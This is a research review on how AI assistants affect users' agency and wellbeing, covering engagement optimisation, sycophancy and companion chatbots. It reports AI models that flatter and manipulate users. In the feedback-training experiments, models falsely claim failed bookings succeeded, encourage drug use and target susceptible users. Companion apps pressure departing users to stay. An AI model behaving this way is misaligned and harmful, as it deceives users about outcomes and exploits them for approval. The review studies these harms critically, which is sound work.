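Some experiments have found that people do better on their own after working with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to an AI system during a learning session scored higher on a later test without it. The session raised scores by about one standard deviation, and AI access added roughly a quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares several such experiments, describes a trial in which the gains were concentrated among participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains when it was taken away. As in the fractions experiment, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the result may partly reflect existing differences between them.

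Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors, some of whom had trained with AI, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. They report that training with AI improved the quality of the colonoscopies the doctors later performed. With so few doctors, differences in individual talent could easily account for the result, but it fits the idea that a system that points things out can teach a beginner where to look.

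All these studies measure what a person can do by how they perform without AI. That makes sense for a student who will sit an exam or a doctor whose system may fail, but less sense for someone who will always need the help. Suppose Nora had severe dyslexia and had relied on friends to write for her since school. With an assistant, she could write to Paul without showing a friend what she wanted to tell him. Her score on an unaided writing test would not improve, but she could act on intentions that she previously had to share or abandon.

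Her agency would still depend on the abilities that any delegation requires. She could have the drafts read aloud to check that they matched what she meant, ask for changes, and decide not to send anything. She would also have more to lose than most users if the assistant began to replace her message with its own version, or if the company withdrew the assistant, because she couldn't easily go back to writing without it.

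## How can a product tuned for engagement work against its own users?

People often use a product for longer than they meant to, even when it does what they ask and nobody has lied to them. A company that measures engagement can easily mistake the extra time for satisfaction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has nearly emptied it. The guest may want more crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The paper models this problem mathematically for feeds of posts and videos, and much of the reasoning also applies to chatbots.

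### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The model divides each user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead, and decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested;
- W is the value of whatever the user could have done instead in the time one item takes;
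- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants to continue;
- p is the chance, after each item, that the impulsive self takes the next one automatically.

Suppose Nora opens a video app. While her reflective self is interested, she gets v from each video and gives up W to watch it, so she gains v − W on average. She loses interest after each video with probability 1 − q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average and brings her (v − W)/(1 − q) in total.

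Her reflective self would now like to stop, but she can leave only when the impulsive self doesn't reach for the next video. On average she watches another p/(1 − p) videos first. She gets nothing from them, and each costs her W. Adding the two phases gives:

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Nora's reflective self knows roughly how her evenings on the app turn out. If she expects negative utility, she doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero.

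The table uses W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9, so a video is worth twice what she would otherwise be doing, and she wants to watch ten on average. It shows the results as the videos become harder to stop watching.

| p | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

If p rises any further, Nora quits. The company would see her sessions double in length and then stop, with no warning in the figures. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value of p that gives the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. As long as she still gains something from her visits, the company can lengthen them by raising p slightly.

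### Why the company can't tell

Suppose the company improves its videos instead, so that Nora stays interested longer. If q rises to 18/19 (about 0.95) and p stays at zero, she watches 19 videos on average and her utility is 19. At p = 0.9 she also watched 19, but her utility was 1. Anyone looking only at session length would see the same increase from 10 to 19 in both cases. Testing the two versions on randomly chosen groups of users wouldn't reveal the difference in utility, because it would only measure session lengths more accurately.

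Session length can also be misleading when the impulsive self has no influence. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If q rises to 0.95 while v falls to 1.4, the average session grows from 10 videos to 20, but utility drops from 10 to 8. AI assistants that people use for practical tasks seem especially prone to this problem. If Nora's assistant needed a dozen drafts to reach wording that a better assistant would have found in three, her assistant would have higher engagement than the better one.

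A product can work against its users even when the company wants only to make them happy. Kleinberg and colleagues assume such a company, which goes wrong because it infers what users want from what they do. A volunteer who wrote a browser extension to reorder people's feeds for their own good would make the same mistake if the extension learned only from their behaviour. A company that earns money from attention could also lose revenue by finding the mistake.

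Content that is hard to put down may also be better for people. Suppose v = 2 + p, so that more gripping videos are also more valuable. Nora then does best at a p of about 0.68, where she watches 12 videos and her utility is 14.7, well above the 10 she had when p was zero. Up to that point, longer sessions mean she is better off. But a company that kept raising p until her sessions stopped growing would reach about 0.95, with sessions of almost 30 videos and a utility of zero again. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximising engagement serves users nearly as well as possible if none of the content is very hard to stop consuming and all of it has roughly equal value.

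### Is the reflective self the real one?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that tastes stay fixed and that each item is independent of the one before. Neither assumption holds in a conversation, where each reply depends on what came earlier and the exchange can change what the user wants. When the assistant's remarks about Paul make Nora angrier, her reflective self may want to go on drafting. The model treats this as a higher q, and so as a pure gain, even though she might later disown her new wish to continue. The model can therefore represent a failure of self-control but not a loss of authenticity.

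They also assume that users predict their own behaviour well enough to avoid an app that makes them worse off. Someone who underestimates p will keep opening the app. At p = 0.95, Nora would watch 29 videos per session and end up 9 units worse off than if she had done something else.

Kleinberg and colleagues' most disputable choice, which they make openly, is to treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences. This leaves out any pleasure the impulsive self takes in the extra videos. Suppose each of the nine extra videos at p = 0.9 gives Nora enjoyment worth half of W. Counting that enjoyment raises her utility from 1 to 5.5. If the enjoyment is worth as much as W, the extra videos leave her no worse off.

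Frankfurt's account of autonomy supports their choice, because people don't, on reflection, endorse the urge to watch one more video. But a reflective judgement can come from a source the person would reject. If Nora thinks comedy clips are a waste of time only because Paul used to say so, her enjoyment of them may be more her own than her disapproval. On Christman's account, she would have to ask how both attitudes arose. A gap between what people do and what they say they want is good evidence of inner conflict, but it doesn't show which attitude is more their own.

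### Evidence from social media

If people had only one set of preferences, they would have little reason to pay for a tool that restricts their own behaviour. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that tested whether people want such a tool. About 2,000 American adults, recruited through Facebook advertisements, installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

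Some participants could use the app to set daily time limits that took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to, but 89 per cent set limits, and over 12 weeks their average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, compared with the control group. They were willing to pay an average of 4.20 dollars to keep the feature for three weeks.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid people 2.50 dollars for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 39 per cent while the payments lasted. Six weeks after the payments ended, these people still spent 12 fewer minutes a day on social media than the control group, which suggests that using it is partly a habit. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habits out of their model.

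Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 per cent of social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 for 13 per cent. Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps, which suggests that users only partly foresee their own behaviour.

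Most of these people were probably in the middle rows of the table, overusing something that was still worth having. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about 20 billion dollars a year across American users. Estimates of the benefit people get from a single large platform run from 50 billion to over 300 billion dollars. Cutting back improved well-being only modestly, by 0.09 standard deviations in the paid group and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 among those who could set limits.

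The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos came to dominate many feeds, so the share of unwanted use may have changed. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting limits that matched how much they said they wanted to use each app. The researchers think simply offering the feature would have had less effect. In their later work, people who left Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks improved by about 0.05 standard deviations on a similar measure of well-being, which again suggests a small average effect.

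Time limits show that people use feeds more than they would like, but not whether the choice of posts is the cause. Milli, Carroll and colleagues examined this on Twitter in February 2023 in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the site's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

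Users rated the tweets selected by the engagement-based ranking slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the selected political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. Time on the site was therefore a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted in general, but a bad one for politics. This fits the model, in which the reliability of engagement as a measure depends on the kind of content.

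Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each person had said they wanted. It contained less anger and less partisan content, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. The feed showed people less hostility towards their own side, but about as much towards the other side. People's considered choices were also biased, which is another reason to be cautious about treating the reflective self as the better judge. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side that people wanted to see.

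The audit examined one ranking system at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also measured reactions to individual tweets. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on how people felt about political opponents.

Some feeds now use longer-term signals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that predicts whether showing an item will lead to a deeper session, to signs of negative engagement, or to an interest the user didn't have before. In tests on users, it raised engagement and retention, the share of people who come back. The system corrects for items that get clicks but then drive people away, though it wouldn't detect people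 who keep coming back and wish they didn't.

### Teaching models to please their users

Chatbots don't usually present a stream of finished items, and rating a reply is more deliberate than watching the next video, but ratings can mislead too. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve users' well-being, warns that ratings collected within a single session favour replies that soothe people and agree with them, even at the expense of longer-term outcomes. This is consistent with *Who's in Charge?*, which found high approval of potentially disempowering conversations.

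Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this risk on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. The model talked to users played by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model towards the replies that these simulated users liked, then repeated the process with the updated model.

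They built four settings in which pleasing the user conflicted with serving them well:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use. The model learned to provide it.
- In bookings, the reservation tool failed and users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure about trying something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks.
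- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

Not everyone would reward bad advice from a therapist, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users doing so. The model learned to recognise those users from what it knew about them, and gave them bad advice while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of the susceptible users at first implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

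The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. If Nora's travel agent did this, she might cancel her Lisbon trip without learning that the reservation system was down. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not distinguish the manipulative models from the original.

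When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so it is weak evidence of anything like an intention. On Klenk's indifference view, the replies count as manipulative without one, because training selected them only for the thumbs up they received.

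The experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does in real products. No real people took part, the researchers designed the settings to bring the problem out, and they call the feedback in the advice setting unrealistic. The models are also old, though there is little reason to expect more capable ones to avoid the problem by themselves. The effect appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models learn to score well without doing what their developers wanted, reports that larger models tend to be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user believes.

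### The same training with real users

The closest real-world counterpart is a Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot partly on the heart reactions that users can leave on its messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a second model to predict hearts and used its score to train the chatbot, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, varying the weight of the heart score between versions. They then tested these versions on the public.

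When training gave hearts a low weight, the chatbot received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version trained without them, and its helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent. With a higher weight, hearts rose by 28 per cent and helpfulness fell by 16 per cent. The replies became more cheerful. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users are perhaps least able to check whether a pleasing reply is good. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

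The chatbot also began saying goodbye too early, because people often leave a heart on a farewell. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and some conversations turned into repeated goodbyes. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Training on approval can therefore shorten conversations, while training on session length would lengthen them. The model learns whatever raises the measure, so the harm depends on which measure the company chose.

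Han and colleagues didn't report the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues had produced. They kept helpfulness and safety scores in the training, which may have prevented it. But they looked mainly at average reactions and samples of replies, so they could easily have missed behaviour that affects only one user in fifty.

A clearer failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company began withdrawing the update three days after release. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying the changes weakened the main signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check".

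Ratings may not have been the only cause. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, including one to the chatbot's memory, had each looked beneficial but may have caused the damage in combination. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but users in the company's trials liked it, and OpenAI released the update.

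### What companies say they optimise for

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. According to the paper, these models "are optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Paid annotators compared replies by how engaging they were. Another model predicted whether a user would write back within ten minutes, and the team used its predictions to help choose training examples.

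Between July 2024 and April 2025 the team released eight new versions and tested each on users for seven days. Seven of them increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in how regularly people used the characters during the week and 19.4 per cent in the amount of use among those who used them. Some of this may reflect real improvement, since the rate at which characters violated their creators' instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent in the team's tests over the course of development. But engagement figures can't distinguish use that reflects better characters from use that people come to regret, and a week is too short to find out whether they regret it.

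One version scored unusually well with the model that predicted users' preferences, but usage fell by 2.9 per cent. The team concluded that it had trained the version too heavily to satisfy an imperfect predictor, and now treats very high scores as a warning. This protects the company from training that fails to raise engagement, but it doesn't protect users when engagement rises at their expense.

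In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the account of the failed update, OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. If OpenAI acts on this, it avoids the error of counting a dozen drafts as better than three. In the same statement, OpenAI says it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

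Return visits are a better sign than session length that a product benefits its users. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive self can prolong a visit, but the reflective self decides whether to begin one. But Nora opens the app whether she expects a utility of 10 or 1, so a return visit shows only that she expects to gain something. If she returns partly from habit, as Allcott and colleagues found with social media, she may not expect to gain anything.

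How a company earns its money affects which of these measures it has reason to trust. *Position* lists usage-based pricing and retention targets among the pressures towards smooth, satisfying conversations, and notes that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes. A flat subscription is better in one respect, because a long conversation uses computing power without bringing in extra revenue. But the company still needs subscribers to renew. OpenAI argues that this aligns its goals with its users', since people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to keep subscribing. They may, but so will people who have come to depend on it. If Nora can no longer write a difficult message by herself, she has a stronger reason to renew than if the assistant had taught her how.

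## What do AI systems built for attachment and approval do to people?

Usage figures can't show how a warm, agreeable AI system affects people, because people who enjoy such systems choose them and keep using them. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to systems that differ only in manner. Several teams have done so since late 2025, some over several weeks. Their results bear on wellbeing, agency and authenticity, which can change separately. Nora could grow sadder about closing the assistant's window while keeping full control over when she closes it, which would affect her wellbeing but not her agency. Her views could also become less authentic without her feeling any worse.

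### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out or continue with it). The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they like less and less. Gambling and substance abuse are the severe cases. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a friendly AI system can make wanting and liking diverge in ordinary adults.

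They started with Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that outside researchers can modify, and trained a steering vector for it, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model's replies in one direction when added to its internal state as it writes. The researchers multiplied the vector by λ, which sets its strength, and tested five values. At −1 the model was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. At +1 it joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had experiences of its own and signalled a strong interest in the user. Users can't override such a setting through conversation as easily as they can override written instructions.

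The trial involved 3,534 British adults. Of these, 2,028 were to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers also assigned each person at random to personal topics or British policy debates, and to a model that could or couldn't draw on their earlier chats. Access to earlier chats made little difference to most results.

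After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (those with λ above zero) about 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from people finding the relationship-seeking versions less engaging, and the rest from people finding the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. Overall ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the two.

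Participants came to want the AI more over the month. Each week, they rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress. These ratings averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. They rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with warmer ones. Attachment also deepens in good human relationships after the early excitement has passed, but people usually come to feel better understood as well. In this study, participants felt less understood as the month went on, and the decline was faster with the warmer versions.

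Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some may have been sorry that a month's routine was ending. To get evidence beyond ratings, the researchers let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in the group that had talked to the AI only once. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two groups, and people were about as likely to say goodbye to the cold versions as to the warm ones.

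Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at an intermediate level of warmth (λ = 0.5), while the most intense version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the median 2025 model corresponds to λ = 0.28. They point out that this is closest to the level with the greatest effect, though it is only slightly closer to 0.5 than to 0. In a survey before the trial, a third of the participants said they had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly general-purpose assistants.

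Responses varied between people. For 23 per cent of participants, wanting rose over the month while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. Most of them would probably have shown this pattern with a relationship-avoiding version too. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead, one more will develop the pattern, a difference of about four percentage points. When people also discussed personal matters, the estimate was one more for every 11.

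None of this shows that anyone lost control of their use. The researchers fixed the schedule, so participants had no chance to use the model more than they intended, and a person can miss something without feeling compelled to use it. The result most relevant to agency is about reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice. Reliance depended more on what people talked about than on how warmly the model replied. Discussing personal topics raised it by almost 9 points, while relationship-seeking by the model raised it by less than 3, and that gap widened over the month.

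The trial has more to do with authenticity. After four weeks, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. A desire isn't inauthentic just because it grows with exposure, since piano lessons can also make someone want to play. On Christman's account, its authenticity would depend on whether these people would feel alienated from the desire once they knew how it had arisen. The trial measured how strong the desire was, which doesn't show whether they would.

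People who had used the relationship-seeking versions also agreed about 5 points more strongly that AI systems are conscious and have feelings, although most still disagreed. Making the same model friendlier is not evidence that it is conscious, so their beliefs shifted even though they had been given no reason to change them.

### Mood, loneliness and wellbeing

Kirk and colleagues found no lasting benefit from warmth. People felt slightly better (2.5 points) after talking to a relationship-seeking version than to a relationship-avoiding one, but this effect faded over the month. At the end, the two groups did not differ in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or in social health, which combined loneliness and social contact. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects.

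People assigned to personal topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to policy debates, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once, while the policy group was better off, so the gap doesn't show that personal conversations harmed them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that these conversations may have replaced something more useful. This explanation relies on a comparison between groups that the researchers hadn't formed at random, and the study used a general model, not one designed for therapy.

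Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues reported in an earlier study that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. In one experiment, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. That finding doesn't contradict the British trial, which mainly compared warm and cold versions of the same model. If talking to any chatbot makes people less lonely, both groups would have benefited and the comparison would not have shown it. The studies' different lengths may also matter, since Kirk and colleagues found that the lift in mood was largest at the start.

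OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in 2025 with 981 people, who used ChatGPT by text or by voice for different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) cites this research as evidence that extensive use can increase loneliness. But the researchers assigned only the kind of conversation, not the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have used it more. Together, these studies give little reason to think that a few weeks with a friendly chatbot harms the average adult's wellbeing or does much lasting good.

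### Being told you are right

Warmth is different from agreement, since an assistant can be friendly while suggesting that Nora is being unfair to Paul, or cold while assuring her that she is right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied agreement in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, particularly what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming a user's actions and self-image, not just their factual claims. An assistant can flatter Nora in this way even while contradicting her, for example by replying that she did what was right for her when she writes that she thinks she did something wrong.

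The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. Part of this result comes from how the researchers selected the cases. Because they included only posts that readers condemned, any adviser who disagreed with the readers would seem too lenient, even one who was equally likely to be too harsh on other posts. However, the researchers reported similar results with other human judges.

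The models also endorsed harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, in 47 per cent of the replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The median model gave a clear verdict on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the statements.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

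After the live conversation, people who had used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects in the imagined conflicts were about one and a half to three times as large. When participants wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement.

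People nonetheless preferred the flattering replies. In the live conversations and the first of the imagined ones, they trusted the sycophantic model 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. People who thought the model more objective were also more influenced by its agreement.

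Neither a machine-like tone nor a label saying that the reply came from an AI system reduced the effect on people's judgement. People who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more, but it didn't influence them more. Telling users that they are talking to an AI system may therefore meet a condition for informed consent without making them harder to influence.

These results concern authenticity more than agency, because participants were just as able to send an apology but fewer of them wanted to. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the result. Prunkl counts presenting information selectively among the threats to authenticity, and a reply that leaves out the other person's side does so even if everything in it is true.

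Two features of the study's design limit its conclusions. The researchers compared endorsement only with disapproval, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from people backing down when criticised. And in the real conflicts nobody knew who was at fault, so some of the people who were less willing to apologise may not have been at fault.

### Three weeks of agreement

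Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, dealt with the missing comparison by building a neutral assistant. One model wrote a reply with no instructions to take sides, and a second pass removed any remaining praise or agreement. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that party's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different things, so both results can be right, but this finding makes it more likely that the earlier effects came partly from the criticism in the comparison group.

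Their main trial followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters with an assistant that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and the rest had no assistant. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement could do the most harm there.

By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic assistant were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than it was for people with the neutral assistant. The sycophantic assistant's users were also less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with others. The researchers attribute part of the difference to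 users comparing the assistant with the people in their lives. Users felt nearly as well understood by the sycophantic assistant as by those people, which may have made those people seem less impressive.

The drop in satisfaction is small and needs confirmation, since the researchers had registered it in advance only as an exploratory measure. They compared the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one, so if the neutral assistant's balanced advice helped people get along better with their friends, some of the gap would reflect that benefit rather than harm from flattery. The researchers detected no effect on how well people felt understood by others, or on how willing they were to admit the limits of their own views.

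The change in where people look for advice matters more for autonomy than the drop in satisfaction. Relational accounts hold that other people can strengthen a person's judgement, and they often do so by disagreeing. Nora's friend Ada, for example, might tell her that the message to Paul is cruel. But in another experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic assistant expected talking to their chosen confidant to take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough. If Nora felt that way, she would be less likely to call Ada, whose opinion is the one most likely to correct the assistant's.

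Many users like sycophantic assistants, which makes it harder to treat sycophancy as something companies impose on them. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of assistant, without labels, and choose which to continue with. Almost 55 per cent chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Wanting to feel understood is a good reason to choose a conversation partner but a weaker reason to accept its verdict on a quarrel, and three short exchanges gave people little chance to see how the two decisions would become mixed.

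### Replies to a goodbye

The clearest experiments on agency test what happens when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 11 to 23 per cent contained a farewell, and people who had exchanged more messages were more likely to include one. A company that wants to keep its users therefore often gets a warning before they leave.

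The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said it was leaving. Two researchers read each companion's reply and found emotional pressure to stay in 374 of 1,000 replies from five of the apps. The paper's abstract gives 43 per cent, but the counts work out to 37.4 per cent, which matches the "more than 37 percent" in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) and the "over one-third" in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026).

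The rates were 59 per cent at PolyBuzz, 57 per cent at Talkie, 31 per cent at Replika, 26.5 per cent at Character.ai and 13.5 per cent at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, designed for mental wellbeing, produced none in 200 replies. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others were implying that leaving would hurt the companion, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing the companion physically holding the user back.

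The replies don't show that a company planned any of this. On three of the apps, the researchers used popular characters, and a character written as a possessive lover may cling because its creator wanted it to. A model can also pick up such lines from the fiction in its training data. The replies can still be manipulative on Klenk's indifference view, which doesn't require a plan. The result for Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave.

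To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
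| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The researchers accurately report that the tactics raised engagement by up to 14 times, but the absolute increase was small. People who got a polite goodbye sent almost nothing further, so even a few extra messages produced a large multiple. The most effective reply kept people chatting for less than a minute and a half longer.

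Participants who were told that Jessie had one more thing to say stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. The other replies mostly kept people talking by making them angry, so they wrote back to object. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and many wrote politely, as if worried about offending a person. Staying out of politeness to a program after saying one is leaving is a small failure of agency, though people often do the same with each other.

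The experiment could not show how often this happens when people want to leave. Participants had to send a farewell after 15 minutes whether or not they wanted to stop, and some may have been glad of an excuse to continue. A prominent button for ending the conversation also appeared once Jessie had replied to the farewell.

The results also help with the dispute over whether manipulation must be hidden. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, curiosity had less influence on people who perceived manipulative intent, as Susser and colleagues would expect. But a companion that grabs someone's arm hides nothing, and people still stayed 47 seconds longer than after a polite goodbye. Klenk's account covers both cases because neither reply gave people a reason to stay.

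Companies could miss manipulative tactics if they rely on complaints to decide which to drop. In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The needy reply and the one in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm made them much more likely to want to leave. The promise of one more thing, which was the most effective tactic, did not, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral reply.

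### Thirty-seven dark patterns

Emotional farewells are one example of a wider group of designs known as dark patterns. Joshi and colleagues, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, collected dark patterns that researchers had described on websites, in games and in other products. They identified 37 that could occur in chatbots and sorted them into five groups. The last column of the table shows what each group threatens.

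| Group | Examples | What is mainly at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting data and memory | Sharing data by default, false assurances of privacy, obstacles to deleting an account | Consent to data collection |
| Misleading information | Claiming to be a therapist, overstating abilities, sycophancy | Accurate beliefs and authentic judgements |
| Putting engagement before autonomy | Prolonging conversations, game-like rewards, unpredictable behaviour | Agency, especially the ability to stop |
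| False social and emotional connection | Simulated vulnerability, emotional language used by default | Authenticity, and agency when the user tries to leave |
| Pressure to pay | Teasers, bait-and-switch offers, unclear advertising | Voluntary consent to purchases |

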